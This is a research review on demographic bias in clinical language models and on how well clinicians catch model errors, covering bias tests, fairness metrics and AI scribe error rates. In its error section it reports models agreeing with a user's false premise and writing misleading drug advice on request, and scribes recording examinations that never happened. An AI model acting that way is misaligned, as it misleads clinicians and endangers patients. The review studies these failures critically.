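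The measured frequency of this language depends heavily on the word list. *Race and Ethnicity and Clinician Linguistic Expressions of Doubt*, a study of 54,936 hospital admission notes, found doubting language in most of them because its word list included routine words such as "denies" and "complains". Black patients' notes were again more likely to contain doubting language. The direction of the gap is therefore fairly consistent, but no single odds ratio describes its size.

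The cause of the disparity is less clear. In Beach and colleagues' study, the odds ratio fell from 1.55 to 1.29 after adjustment for factors such as insurance, substance use and hospital department. Sun and colleagues warn that adjusting for insurance and illness may hide some of the disparity, because unequal access to care affects both. They also accept that a word like "noncompliant" may reflect professional habit more than an individual doctor's prejudice.

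*Negative Descriptors of Patients With Sickle Cell Disease* (Wesevich, Vangelatos and colleagues, 2026) reports that patients with sickle cell disease had 2.46 times other Black patients' odds of being described negatively, but similar odds to patients with opioid use disorder. Wesevich and colleagues suggest that bias against sickle cell patients, who often need opioids for severe pain, may have more to do with the drugs than with race.

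The wording of a clinical note can affect a model's advice. In *Artificial Intolerance*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) wrote neutral and stigmatising versions of invented cases, kept the vital signs and test results identical, and asked nine language models to choose a treatment. One stigmatising sentence shifted the choices towards less care, and more sentences shifted them further. The wording had a far larger effect than the patient's stated race, age or gender. The scoring treated more intensive care as better, which isn't always true, and real notes are messier than these cases. But Sun and colleagues cite an experiment with a similar result, in which Goddu and colleagues found that clinicians planned less aggressive pain treatment after reading a stigmatising note.

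### Proxy labels

A proxy label is a recorded quantity that developers use in place of the one that matters. Suppose a hospital wants to offer extra nursing support to its sickest patients. It has no direct measure of sickness, so it trains a model to predict next year's spending on each patient and offers support if the prediction is $9,000 or more.

Two groups of patients are equally ill, but one has better access to care. Treating a chronic condition costs $2,500 a year per patient in that group and $1,500 in the other, because patients in the second group see doctors less often.

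| Chronic conditions | Cost with better access | Cost with worse access |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | $7,500 | $4,500 |
| 4 | $10,000 (support) | $6,000 |
| 5 | $12,500 (support) | $7,500 |
| 6 | $15,000 (support) | $9,000 (support) |

Patients with better access to care qualify with four health conditions, while other patients need six. This could happen even if the model predicted every cost perfectly, so checking the accuracy of its cost predictions would not reveal the problem.

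Obermeyer and colleagues' *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019) examined a commercial algorithm that American health systems used to decide who should get extra help with complex health needs. The algorithm, which affected millions of patients, predicted health care costs. At the same risk score, Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients. Correcting the disparity would have raised Black patients' share of the extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%. The study covered only one algorithm, so these percentages may not apply to others.

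The same problem affects language models, although that algorithm was not one. Developers train EHR foundation models to predict the next recorded event, so almost every prediction relies on a proxy. For example, the model learns who is diagnosed with anxiety rather than who has it. Adam and colleagues found that nurses discussed anxiety much more often in their notes on White patients, and they cite research showing that doctors underdiagnose it in Black patients.

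More data can make the problem worse. Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024), in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, worked out when developers should leave a detail out. Call the true outcome Y, the proxy Y′, the detail Z and the other information X. If the model's prediction is linear in Z, leaving Z out gives better predictions of Y whenever these two quantities have opposite signs:

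E[Cov(Y, Z | X)] and E[Cov(Y′, Z | X)]

When a model uses cost as a proxy for illness, a detail in the record may be associated with higher cost but less illness among otherwise similar patients, or the reverse. Suppose two patients each cost $6,000 last year, and one of them lives next door to a hospital. She goes in for minor problems, so she was probably less ill than the other patient. But she may well cost more than the other patient next year, because she will still live next to the hospital. Adding her address to the model would improve its predictions of cost but make them a worse guide to illness.

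This rule is hard to apply because developers rarely know the true outcome. It's even harder to apply to a language model that reads whole notes, because nobody chooses the details one at a time.

A better label is usually the more practical remedy. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* presents a tool for comparing candidate labels, such as total costs and the number of active chronic conditions. Its developers tested it on the problem Obermeyer and colleagues studied and report that 1,024 patients, 3% of the available data, were enough to pick the least biased label.

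### What a general model has already absorbed

A general language model trains on textbooks, research papers and websites before a hospital uses it, and some of that material is out of date. For decades, doctors interpreted lung tests differently by race, so a lower lung capacity could count as normal for a Black patient. *Promoting Equity In Clinical Decision Making* reports that in 2023 an American Thoracic Society panel rejected this use of race, after concern that doctors were missing lung disease in Black patients. A model trained on the older books and papers can still repeat the race-based interpretation.

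In 2023, Omiye and colleagues found that four commercial models repeated debunked claims about racial differences in lung capacity and pain thresholds, according to *Same child, different risk* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026).

Models can also exaggerate a real pattern. *From Promising Capabilities to Pervasive Bias* cites a study in which researchers asked GPT-4 to describe cases of sarcoidosis, an inflammatory disease. GPT-4 described the patient as Black 97% of the time. Sarcoidosis is more common among Black Americans than White Americans, but many White people also have it, and a model with this association might be less likely to suggest the diagnosis for them.

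Models newer than GPT-4 also make assumptions about groups. Wang and colleagues asked seven of them which of two ten-year-olds had the higher risk of obesity, with all other conditions equal. The models picked the low-income child in 40 of 42 decisions, and most usually picked a Black or Hispanic child over a White one. Western models tended to choose the rural child and Chinese models the urban child, although every prompt was in English. Differences in training text could explain that split, but so could differences in how the companies adjusted the models after training.

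### Why deleting race doesn't solve the problem

Calloway's structured record lists her as Black, and her note doesn't mention race. A hospital could delete the entry and train a model without giving it anyone's race, but the model might still be able to infer it, much as BERT inferred patients' sex and borough from de-identified notes at NYU Langone.

Adam and colleagues tested whether models could tell Black patients from White patients using nurses' notes for 28,032 patients in Boston and 29,807 at Columbia University's hospital in New York. Before training the models, they removed explicit references to race from both sets of notes, and also removed neighbourhoods and other local clues from the Columbia notes. The best models reached an AUC of 0.83 in Boston and 0.78 in New York, where 0.5 is chance. After the team deleted the 25 most revealing words for each race from the Boston notes,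 the AUC was still 0.73.

Some of the clues were medical, such as sickle cell disease and asthma, and others were social, such as "kosher" and "Bible". A few suggested differences in care. For example, words for redness, bruising and rashes pointed to White patients, although nurses should look for these signs in everyone. Among married women in Boston, the notes mentioned a husband for 64% of White patients and 50% of Black patients.

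The team also showed ten of the notes to 42 physicians, who guessed the patient's race correctly 54% of the time. Adam and colleagues conclude that human reviewers could not tell if a model was relying on race. The comparison between the physicians and the model is weaker than it looks, because the team chose four notes that the model had got right, four that it had got wrong and two that it was unsure about. On those ten notes, the model did no better than the physicians. The best models also used all of a patient's notes, while the physicians judged one note at a time.

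A simulation then showed how inferred race can affect treatment recommendations. The researchers took real notes from 2,014 Black and 2,014 White patients and invented a condition that was equally common in both groups but that simulated doctors treated less often in Black patients. A model trained on those decisions, without the patients' race, also recommended treatment less often for Black patients. When the gap in the doctors' decisions was 10 points, the gap in the model's recommendations was 3 points. When the doctors' gap was 30 points, the model's was nearly 10. Removing race may have reduced the bias, but it didn't eliminate it.

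Removing the notes as well may not be enough to hide a patient's race. Velichkovska and colleagues trained models to predict race from only heart rate, breathing rate, blood pressure and oxygen level, using 844 Black and 844 White patients matched for age, sex, diagnosis and severity. The best model reached an AUC of 0.74. Pulse oximeter readings were the most useful input. In a version without blood pressure, the AUC was 0.72 with oximeter readings and 0.60 with oxygen levels from blood samples, so the oximeter's error apparently helps the model predict race.

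Deleting race from the data also makes it harder for a hospital to check whether its model works equally well for patients of all races.

### When model-written text becomes training data

Sun and colleagues cite a study of hospital progress notes in which clinicians had typed only 18% of the text from scratch. Language models could spread old wording further. For example, a model might summarise Calloway's history as "noncompliant with medication" and leave out the nausea. If her next doctor signed the summary, it would become part of her record, and a developer might later train another model on it, so one doctor's choice of word would look like the view of several.

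Studies have documented separate parts of this loop. Clinicians copy old text, software already drafts notes, and Huang and colleagues showed that a stigmatising sentence can change a model's advice. But none of these studies followed a biased phrase from a model's draft into the record and then into a new model, so they can't show how much bias the loop adds. The loop could reduce bias if the software describes patients more neutrally than a tired doctor would.

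Doctors' decisions could form a similar loop. If a model underestimates infections in a group that doctors rarely test, and doctors follow its advice, they will test that group even less, and the next dataset will contain fewer of its cases. Chang and colleagues warn about this possibility but did not observe it. Hospitals could make the text loop easier to study and break by marking which parts of a note a model wrote, so that developers could leave those parts out of training.

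### When group differences matter for care

Some differences between groups are real and not the result of bias. Sickle cell disease is more common in Black patients, and a model that ignored this might suggest the diagnosis too late. Wang and colleagues point out that body mass index thresholds for Asian people differ from Western ones. Doctors use lower thresholds because Asian patients tend to develop diabetes at lower weights, so a model that applied one threshold to everyone could miss some of these cases. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues' results also support keeping information when a label's errors are purely random, because extra details then generally improve predictions of the true outcome.

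*Ethical Considerations for Machine Learning Research Using Free-Text Electronic Medical Records* warns that equalising how notes describe different groups may also mask unequal treatment. For example, when Adam and colleagues removed the common skin-related words from the Boston notes, the AUC for predicting race fell from 0.83 to 0.76, but if nurses had overlooked bruises on darker skin, those bruises would still be missing from the record.

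Race is often a rough substitute for something a hospital could measure directly, such as skin tone for oximeter readings or a blood test result for sickle cell disease. Where no direct measure exists, keeping race in a model seems justified if it improves predictions of an outcome that hospitals record equally well for every group. Death in hospital probably meets that condition, but spending does not, and neither does any diagnosis that depends heavily on who gets tested.

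## Measuring demographic bias in model output

A hospital can test a model for demographic bias by changing the race or sex in a patient's description and seeing whether the model's advice changes. It can also compare the model's predictions with what happened to real patients in each group. The two methods can disagree, because a model could ignore every mention of race and still make more mistakes about Black patients if their records are less complete.

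### The counterfactual vignette test

In a counterfactual vignette test, researchers give a model the same short case description, usually invented, several times and change only the patient's demographics. For example, one copy might begin "61-year-old Black woman" and another "61-year-old White man". Both would describe the same chest tightness, diabetes and medication, and the researchers would ask each time how soon the patient should see a cardiologist.

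*Implicit Bias in Large Language Model Diagnosis of Eating Disorders* explains that nobody can observe what diagnosis a real patient would have received as a member of another group, but researchers can easily run a model on both versions of a case. Language models usually choose their words partly at random and can give different answers to identical prompts, so researchers have to repeat each version, or use many cases, to separate the effect of the label from noise. The label caused any difference beyond that noise, although the test can't show why the model responded to it.

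### Urgency, scans and mental health referrals

Mahmud Omar and a team at Mount Sinai, a New York hospital system, published the best-known test for this bias in *Nature Medicine* in April 2025. They gave nine language models 1,000 emergency department cases, each in 32 versions with different patient backgrounds, and collected more than 1.7 million recommendations. According to Mount Sinai's *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?* (2025), the models more often recommended CT or MRI scans for high-income patients and more often advised no further testing for low-income patients.

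*Study Finds AI Medical Tools Show Bias*, a summary from UCSF CODEX at the University of California, San Francisco, reports that the models were much more likely to recommend urgent care, invasive procedures or mental health evaluations for patients labelled as Black, unhoused or LGBTQIA+, even when these weren't clinically necessary. Bias can therefore lead to too much care as well as too little, with homeless patients at risk of unnecessary procedures and low-income patients at risk of missed diagnoses.

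The size of the mental health effect is less certain. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* (Tzortzatou Nanopoulou, 2026) gives a figure of six to seven times more often for LGBTQIA+ labels. A later test by a team that included some of the same researchers, *Sociodemographic Bias in Large Language Model–Assisted Gastroenterology* (Levartovsky, Omar and colleagues, 2025), found much smaller gaps. The team wrote 100 stomach and bowel cases with OpenAI's o1 model and had two specialists check them. They ran ten models on 33 labelled versions and one unlabelled version of each case.

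The models' odds of recommending a mental health assessment were 1.63 times as high for Black unhoused patients as for patients with no label, 1.50 times as high for Black transgender women and 1.49 times as high for low-income patients. If the models recommended an assessment for 20% of unlabelled patients, an odds ratio of 1.5 would mean they recommended one for about 27% of the labelled group. Part of that gap may be defensible, since a doctor might reasonably ask a homeless patient about mental health whatever the complaint. But a model, or a doctor who relies on it, could mistake a bowel disease for a psychological problem.

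In *New Model, Old Risks?*, Omar, Agbareia and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-5 on 500 emergency cases with 32 demographic labels. They found no improvement over GPT-4o, and GPT-5 apparently did worse on several measures.

A test of ChatGPT Health, which OpenAI launched for consumers in January 2026, had a different result. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* describes 60 cases written by clinicians, each in 16 versions. Epocrates' *ChatGPT under-triages high-risk emergencies in structured evaluation* (2026) reports no significant effect of race or gender. With only 960 responses, the test could have missed small effects, but it did detect a large one. The odds of less urgent advice were 11.7 times as high when the case played down the symptoms. The system gave advice that was not urgent enough in 52% of the emergencies, which is a more serious problem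 than any demographic gap in the test.

### Triage with real emergency records

*From Promising Capabilities to Pervasive Bias* tested seven models on real hospital records, which are less tidy than invented cases. The researchers took the triage records of 205 emergency patients from a public sample of MIMIC and made 12 copies of each, one for each combination of two sexes and six racial categories. After dropping patients with too much missing data, they had 2,280 scenarios. Each model rated every scenario from 1 (needs immediate treatment) to 5 (not urgent).

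GPT-4o-mini showed the largest gap. Its average rating was 2.38 for Native Hawaiian women and 3.05 for White men, a difference of two thirds of a level for the same symptoms. Claude 3 Sonnet averaged 2.68 for women and 2.95 for men. o3-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash showed no statistically significant difference by sex, race or the two combined. All of o3-mini's group averages were between 2.83 and 2.91.

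The paper states that White men were the lowest priority in every model, but its figures show this in only three of the seven, and one of those three is a tie. The overall pattern is still surprising because it reverses the usual disparities in American care. The paper suggests that safety training may have accidentally created these preferences, which is plausible but untested.

A model that treats racial groups equally can still be unsafe. In a separate test on 1,000 MIMIC patients, o3-mini rated 43% as less urgent than the triage nurse had, compared with 32% for GPT-4o. Some of these lower ratings may have been right, since nurses also make mistakes, but a hospital that chose o3-mini only for its equal treatment could delay care for patients of every race.

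### Stereotypes that safety training leaves in place

Developers train models to refuse openly prejudiced requests. *Implicit bias in safety-aligned large language models* (Jia, Wen and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models for any subtler stereotypes that remain after this training. It adapted the implicit association test from psychology. In one version, the model must assign words such as "reliable" and "non-compliant" to either White or Black patients.

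The score is the share of positive words assigned to the favoured group, plus the share of negative words assigned to the other group, minus 1. A model that gave White patients four of five positive words and Black patients three of five negative words would score 0.8 + 0.6 − 1 = 0.4. A score of 0 means no stereotype and 1 means a complete one. The average was 0.38 over all topics and 0.61 for race. On words about compliance, GPT-4o scored 0.997, so it assigned almost all the negative words, like the "noncompliant" in Calloway's note, to Black patients.

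In a second task, the models wrote short profiles of two people from different groups and then made a decision about them, such as which patient was more likely to follow treatment. About 66% of the valid decisions matched the stereotype, compared with an average of 50% expected from an unbiased model. Socioeconomic status strongly affected results on the word task but had very little effect on these decisions.

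Both tasks force a choice. A model that must call one of two patients "resistant" without evidence about either can only guess or use a stereotype, and a doctor would rarely ask it to. According to the paper's abstract, stronger associations on the word task predicted discriminatory choices, but the odds ratios in the results are below 1 (0.17 for race), which means that stronger associations went with fewer stereotyped decisions. Jia and colleagues acknowledge this in their results and suggest that obvious bias may trigger a model's safety training. Whatever the reason, a bad score on the word task is a poor guide to how a model would treat a patient.

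### Which groups to test

Most of these tests use American racial categories, which would miss important differences in other countries. Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care*, tested three Chinese models (Qwen, Ernie and Baichuan) on 19 cases. They varied the patient's sex, income, education, health insurance and ethnicity (Han, China's majority group, or minority). They gave each model 32 versions of each case, 25 times each, and collected 45,600 responses in total.

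Insurance had the clearest effect. The models recommended sending uninsured patients to another hospital 4.5 percentage points more often than insured ones. The gaps were smaller for ethnic minorities (1.1 points) and people on low incomes (0.8 points). Liu and colleagues interpret these referrals as a way of turning away patients who may not be able to pay, which they say reflects economic realities in Chinese healthcare. Unlike the Mount Sinai team, they found no difference in recommendations for scans.

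The patient's description also changed how highly the models ranked the correct diagnosis in 11 of the 19 cases, but no group consistently did worse. Individual effects could still be very large. In a case of panic attacks, Qwen included the correct diagnosis among its top three for 98% of patients with little education and 31% of those with a university education. Averaging over all the cases would hide such a gap.

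Model output can also vary with where a patient lives. Bai, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Sociodemographic Biases*, had GPT-4 write 9,600 nursing plans for a heart patient who became upset after a failed attempt to insert a drip. On a five-point scale, nurses who reviewed 500 of the plans rated those for city residents 0.22 points higher for completeness than those for rural residents, but 0.09 points lower for safety. These differences are small and come from a single scenario. A hospital testing for bias should probably choose groups from its own patients, including any that local doctors are known to treat differently.

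### Invented patients who are nearly all men

Bias can also affect the synthetic patient records that models generate. In 2025, researchers had seven open models write 140,000 records covering 20 diseases, and compared the patients' demographics with American health statistics. Men make up about 52% of Americans with high blood pressure, but 96% of those in Llama 2 13B's records. Women make up about 76% of people with multiple sclerosis, but 97% of those in Qwen-14B's records. The share of Hispanic patients was about 12 percentage points too low on average. Larger models tended to exaggerate more, although the trend was not statistically significant.

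Newer models designed to reason step by step have the same problem. *Evaluating the Potential of Reasoning Large Language Models* reports on 36,000 cases from o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, covering 18 conditions. In 14 of the conditions, o3-mini misrepresented at least one racial group by more than 20%, and DeepSeek-R1 did so in 16. In Liu and colleagues' tests, Baichuan generated no ethnic minority patients.

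This probably happens because a model writes one record at a time and tends to pick a typical patient each time. If 52% of patients are men, "male" is the best guess for any single record, but a model that always makes that guess will produce only male patients. Researchers could avoid much of this by drawing each patient's sex and race from real statistics and having the model write only the rest. The symptoms and histories might still follow stereotypes, so researchers would need to check those too.

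### Newer models and false alarms

Developers replace models quickly, and many of those tested above are already out of date. Two tests of newer models found much smaller effects, though both examined image reading rather than emergency care.

In *Demographic prompt cues shift clinical recommendations in multimodal large language models*, Saravi, Winkler and colleagues (2026) gave 705 dental X-rays to GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash in March 2026. Each X-ray came with the same patient history and either one of ten combinations of race and sex or no demographic details. All three models changed their recommendations slightly. For example, the treatment GPT-5.4 recommended for Hispanic patients was more invasive by 0.05 points on a five-point scale. None of the shifts on the rating scales exceeded 6% of one level.

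The models' answers differed from each other far more than they varied with patients' demographic details. Without any demographic details, their diagnoses matched about as often as they would by chance. A dentist's choice of model would therefore affect a patient's treatment more than the patient's race would. Saravi and colleagues did not check which diagnoses were right, so they describe their results as sensitivity to demographic labels, not clinical bias.

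*Assessing and mitigating demographic bias in large language models for diagnostic radiology* (Horiuchi, Tatekawa and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on 286 published radiology cases, each with eight combinations of race and sex. It found ten significant differences in accuracy between racial groups and four between the sexes, and concluded that the models were biased.

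The evidence for that conclusion is weak. The team made 216 comparisons by race and counted a result as significant if chance alone would produce it less than 5% of the time. About 11 of these comparisons would pass that test even if race had no effect. For sex, the design implies 72 comparisons, of which three or four would pass by chance. The team chose not to correct for this because the study was exploratory. The results are compatible with either a small bias or none.

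### What vignettes miss, and how clinicians compare

Vignettes usually state a patient's race or income prominently in the first line. Real notes often omit race, as Calloway's does, so a vignette test may exaggerate the effect of a label. It may also miss bias that works through other details, such as stigmatising language, because it changes only the label. Saravi and colleagues found that even including race and sex fields marked "Not stated" changed some models' output compared with leaving the fields out.

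A changed answer can also be correct. Sex and ethnicity can be relevant to a diagnosis, and a patient with no home may need a different discharge plan. Researchers can choose cases where the label shouldn't matter, or ask clinicians which differences are justified. The Mount Sinai study compared the models with doctors' judgement, and UCSF CODEX says the differences did not match what doctors would recommend.

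That still does not measure how much doctors' own decisions vary with the label. *Evaluating and addressing demographic disparities in medical large language models* (Omar, Sorin and colleagues, 2025) reviews 24 studies published up to July 2024 and describes only one that compared a model's diagnoses with physicians' across racial groups. That study found no significant racial difference in GPT-4's accuracy.

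A hospital can't tell whether a model would make its care more or less equal without comparing the model's recommendations with its doctors' decisions. Suppose its doctors order a scan for 30% of White patients and 20% of similar Black patients, while a model recommends one for 28% and 24%. The model is biased, but following it would narrow the gap from 10 percentage points to 4. Researchers could make this comparison by giving doctors and models the same vignettes.

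The published studies probably overstate how common bias is, because researchers and journals have less interest in null results. The review includes a warning about this, but its own main count also overstates bias. The count is 22 of 24 studies, while the review's table lists four that found little or no bias.

### Equal selection rates, equal error rates and calibration

Vignette tests can't show how often a model is right about real patients. For that, a hospital has to run the model on past records and compare its predictions with the outcomes in each group. Tzortzatou Nanopoulou lists three common measures of fairness that the people who oversee these systems should understand:

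- **Equal selection rates** (demographic parity) means that the model flags the same share of each group.
- **Equal error rates** (equalised odds) means that it finds the same share of ill patients in each group and wrongly flags the same share of healthy ones.
- **Calibration** means that a predicted risk is equally accurate in each group, so that about 30 of every 100 patients with a predicted risk of 30% turn out to be ill.

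For a model that answers only yes or no, the nearest equivalent to calibration is that a positive result is equally likely to be right in each group.

Suppose a disease affects 20% of group A and 10% of group B, and a hospital tests a model on 1,000 patients from each. In both groups, the model finds 80% of the ill patients (its sensitivity) and wrongly flags 10% of the healthy ones (its false positive rate).

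| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with the disease | 200 | 100 |
| Ill patients flagged | 160 | 80 |
| Healthy patients flagged | 80 | 90 |
| All patients flagged | 240 (24%) | 170 (17%) |
| Chance that a positive result is right | 66.7% | 47.1% |

The error rates are equal, but the selection rates are not, and a positive result is much less reliable in group B. The reason is that:

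odds that a flagged patient is ill = odds of illness in the group × (sensitivity ÷ false positive rate)

A flag multiplies the odds of illness by 8 in both groups. The odds before flagging are 1 to 4 in group A and 1 to 9 in group B, so the odds for a flagged patient are 2 to 1 in group A and 8 to 9 in group B.

Equalising one measure across the groups makes another unequal. To make a positive result as reliable in group B as in group A, while still finding 80% of the ill patients, the model would have to cut its false positive rate in group B to 4.4%. Healthy people in group A would then be more than twice as likely to get a false alarm as those in group B. To equalise the selection rates instead, the model could flag 240 people in group B, but only 100 people in that group are ill, so at least 140 of the flags would be wrong.

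Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan proved in 2016 that a risk score generally can't meet three conditions at once: being calibrated in two groups, giving ill patients the same average score in both groups, and giving healthy patients the same average score in both groups. The exceptions are when the disease is equally common in the two groups or the predictions are perfect. Chouldechova published a similar proof for yes-or-no predictions in 2017.

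A hospital has to decide which measure matters most for each use. If a positive result leads to a cheap blood test, missing ill patients is the main danger, and equal sensitivity seems the best aim. The reliability of a positive result matters more when that result leads to surgery. Equal selection rates make sense for uses such as invitations to join a study, where no group has a greater medical need.

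Equal selection rates are the easiest to check because doing so doesn't require knowing which patients were ill, but without that information the comparison can mislead. Omar and colleagues' review describes a study in which GPT-3.5 predicted death for 56.5% of White patients and up to 62.3% of Black patients. This gap shows bias only if the groups' real death rates differed by less.

The other measures depend on the records being accurate. If doctors test group B less often, some of the 90 flagged patients recorded as healthy in that group may have an undiagnosed illness. If 30 of them did, a positive result in group B would be correct 64.7% of the time, almost the same as in group A. A hospital could check this by testing a random sample of patients from both groups.

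### Attempts to reduce bias

The simplest remedy is to change the prompt. UCSF CODEX reports that prompting reduced bias in 67% of cases with GPT-4o in the Mount Sinai study, though this figure doesn't measure how much the bias fell. Jia and colleagues told models to be fair and impartial, which lowered GPT-4o's average score on the word association test by 0.26. The reduction for DeepSeek-V3 was similar but not statistically significant. When GPT-4o reviewed and corrected DeepSeek-V3's answers, the average score fell by 0.47, and bias decreased in three quarters of the topics. These results are only for the word test, where a model can easily detect a stereotype, so they don't show that the models' medical decisions became fairer.

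The triage researchers added detailed guidelines to the prompt to make the models reason before answering. The table shows how much more urgently each model then rated Native Hawaiian women than White men, in levels of the five-point scale. A negative number means the model rated White men as more urgent.

| Model | Ordinary prompt | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.66 | 0.23 |
| GPT-4o | 0.05 | −0.14 |
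| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.62 | 0.12 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 0.50 | −0.02 |

With reasoning, the large gaps shrank a lot, but GPT-4o's agreement with the triage nurses on the 1,000 MIMIC patients fell from 57% to 51%. It also rated more patients as less urgent than the nurses had (36%, up from 32%). On a Korean dataset, where experts had reviewed the ratings, accuracy hardly changed, so the MIMIC result may partly reflect errors by the nurses.

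Horiuchi and colleagues also report that asking models to think step by step removed all the significant differences in their radiology test. The original differences may have been due to chance, so this is weak evidence that the prompt helped. Reasoning doesn't always remove stereotypes. In Jia and colleagues' word test, DeepSeek's reasoning model scored 0.32, compared with 0.47 for its standard model. The reasoning model sometimes justified a biased choice with a plausible medical argument.

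Developers can also change the training data. In de-identification, training on more varied identifiers closed most of the gap between language groups, but that task has a known right answer for every word. More balanced data would help less with a diagnosis that doctors have recorded unequally, because each additional record could contain the same error.

Changing what the model predicts can help in that situation. Obermeyer and colleagues worked with the developer of the cost-prediction algorithm they had studied, and a version that predicted a combination of health and cost reduced their measure of racial bias by 84%. The same approach could work for an EHR foundation model if the records contain a better outcome to predict.

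Another approach is to train a model with a penalty for treating groups differently. Pfohl, Foryciarz and Shah tested such penalties on models that predict outcomes from health records and reported in 2021 that pushing the groups' predictions closer together almost always made the model worse within each group. Such penalties can make groups more equal by making predictions less accurate for everyone.

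A hospital can also use a different threshold for each group without changing the model. Suppose a model finds 80% of ill patients in group A but only 60% in group B, which has 100 ill and 900 healthy patients. Lowering the threshold in group B until the model finds 80% there would identify 20 more ill patients, but if the false positive rate rose from 5% to 10%, it would also flag 45 more healthy ones. That might be acceptable if the follow-up test is a blood test, but not if it is a biopsy. The method requires knowing each patient's group at the time of the decision, and using race in this way may raise legal problems. It also works only for models that give a risk estimate, such as Comet, because a language model that only writes "refer to cardiology" has no threshold to adjust.

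Few studies have tested any of these methods on current language models in medicine. Only seven of the 24 studies in Omar and colleagues' review tried to reduce bias. Six reported an improvement, but three of the seven used older models such as BERT, and one of those dealt with legal text. The review also cites a survey of AI decision tools approved by the US Food and Drug Administration, which found that none had included a bias evaluation. A hospital that buys such a tool may therefore have to measure its accuracy for each group itself, and again after any attempt to make the tool fairer.

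## How well clinicians catch a model's errors

Most hospitals that use language models rely on a clinician to check the output before signing or acting on it. Clinicians correct many mistakes this way, but in experiments they have also missed a large share, sometimes even after training in how models go wrong.

### What goes wrong in a model's text

Suppose a model summarises Ruth Calloway's note for a doctor who has never met her. It could make several kinds of mistake:

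| Kind of error | What the summary might contain |
|---|---|
| Invented fact | "Chest clear on examination", although the note records no examination |
| Omission | Her diabetes and chest tightness, but not the rash she gets from penicillin |
| Wrong date | Chest tightness since November, the month her husband died |
| Another person's details | A heart attack that belongs in a different patient's record |
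| Agreement with a mistaken user | An explanation of why metformin is working, because the doctor asked why it was |

Similar mistakes occur in practice. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) describes drafts that an AI scribe wrote from recorded consultations at UC Davis Health in California. One draft listed a spouse's anxiety medication as the patient's own. Another confused a drug stopped years earlier with one stopped the day before. One of the errors that doctors rated most serious was an incorrect statement that a patient should continue their current dose of metformin.

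In *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review*, a model's summary described a patient's narrowed heart valve as "severe" when it was "moderate". This one-word error could lead a doctor towards the wrong treatment.

Models also tend to go along with a user's false premise. Chen and colleagues (*npj Digital Medicine*, 2025) asked five models to write misleading medical advice, such as telling people to switch from a brand-name drug to its generic version because the brand was unsafe. Some models complied every time, even though they could identify the two as the same drug.

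Omissions are probably the hardest errors for clinicians to catch. A clinician who knows the patient may notice an invented drug because it appears in the summary. The same clinician would notice a missing penicillin rash only by remembering it or checking the record, which the summary is meant to make unnecessary.

### How often it happens

At UC Davis, 31 doctors used the scribe for 7,545 notes in July and August 2024 and rated 356 of the drafts. They found omissions in 18%, invented content in 11.5%, and real information that the software had misattributed or wrongly included in 9.3%. About 5.3% of the drafts had an error that could cause serious harm if left uncorrected. The doctors were volunteers rating drafts of their own consultations, so these figures exclude any errors they missed.

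The doctors changed a median of 9% of the words and left 14.9% of 960 drafts unchanged. Editing so little isn't necessarily careless, since 68% of the rated drafts had no reported problems.

Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *One note in three*, ran 142 recorded or scripted consultations, none with real patients, through three commercial scribes. Language models searched the 565 resulting notes for errors, and a panel of two models tried to refute each suspected error. In 31.3% of the notes, the panel failed to refute at least one. Two of the three products documented a physical examination for telephone consultations. The rate falls to 24.8% if the count excludes invented identities and dates, which a connection to the patient's record might have prevented.

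A physician on the team agreed with 20 of 21 sampled findings, and an outside clinician agreed with all 12 in another sample. Fox works for Composo, which evaluates AI output and so has some interest in the result, but the team published its prompts and findings.

Error rates like these depend heavily on how researchers count. When Fox and colleagues gave their reviewing models a lenient instruction instead of a strict one, the share of suspected errors that survived review rose from 9.3% to 79.0%. Rates also depend on whether researchers count by sentence or by note. Tzortzatou Nanopoulou cites a study by Asgari and colleagues that found invented content in 1.47% of sentences, and 44% of those sentences could have affected diagnosis or treatment. If such errors were independent, a 30-sentence note would have a 36% chance of containing at least one. Software with an error rate of 1.47% per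 sentence could therefore be similar in quality to software with a rate of 31% per note.

Doctors also make mistakes, so it helps to compare their error rates with those of the models. In *Quality Evaluation of Large Language Model–Assisted Generation*, a 2026 study of ward-round records for poisoned patients, GPT-5.1 left out an average of 1.45 items per record and DeepSeek 1.62, compared with 0.68 for doctors. The doctors and both models invented facts about equally often, roughly once in every four records.

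A Dutch hospital had a similar result with an older model, GPT-4o, built into its Epic record system. In *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries* (Mehri, Nadalini and colleagues, 2026), clinicians compared 292 pairs of summaries, one by the model and one by a doctor, without knowing which was which. They rated the model's summaries less complete but equally correct. Both reviewers would have trusted 85.3% of the model's summaries and 95.5% of the doctors'. Nobody had edited the model's text, so the gap gives some idea of how much a reviewing doctor would need to fix.

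An error that a reviewer misses can spread. *AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop* (2026) added AI-written notes to MIMIC records that predate language models, then had other models summarise the result. It reports that tentative diagnoses with no support in the record passed into the summaries, and that standard quality scores did not detect them.

### What reviewers find and miss

In a 2025 simulation by Biro and colleagues, primary care doctors reviewed AI-drafted messages to patients, some with planted errors. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) reports that the doctors caught only about a quarter to a third of the errors. They missed omissions and factual errors at about the same rate, which counts against the idea that omissions are much harder for people to catch. Messages are shorter than summaries of a whole record, so the result may not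 apply to those summaries.

Bedi, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, gave clinicians at Stanford a source document and a model's summary of it, and asked them to highlight important content missing from the summary. Without help, the clinicians found 50.4% of the omissions, taking about 11 minutes per document. Everyday review probably finds fewer, because doctors rarely have that much time or look only for omissions. But GPT-5 supplied the list of omissions, so some apparent misses may be disagreements about what was important.

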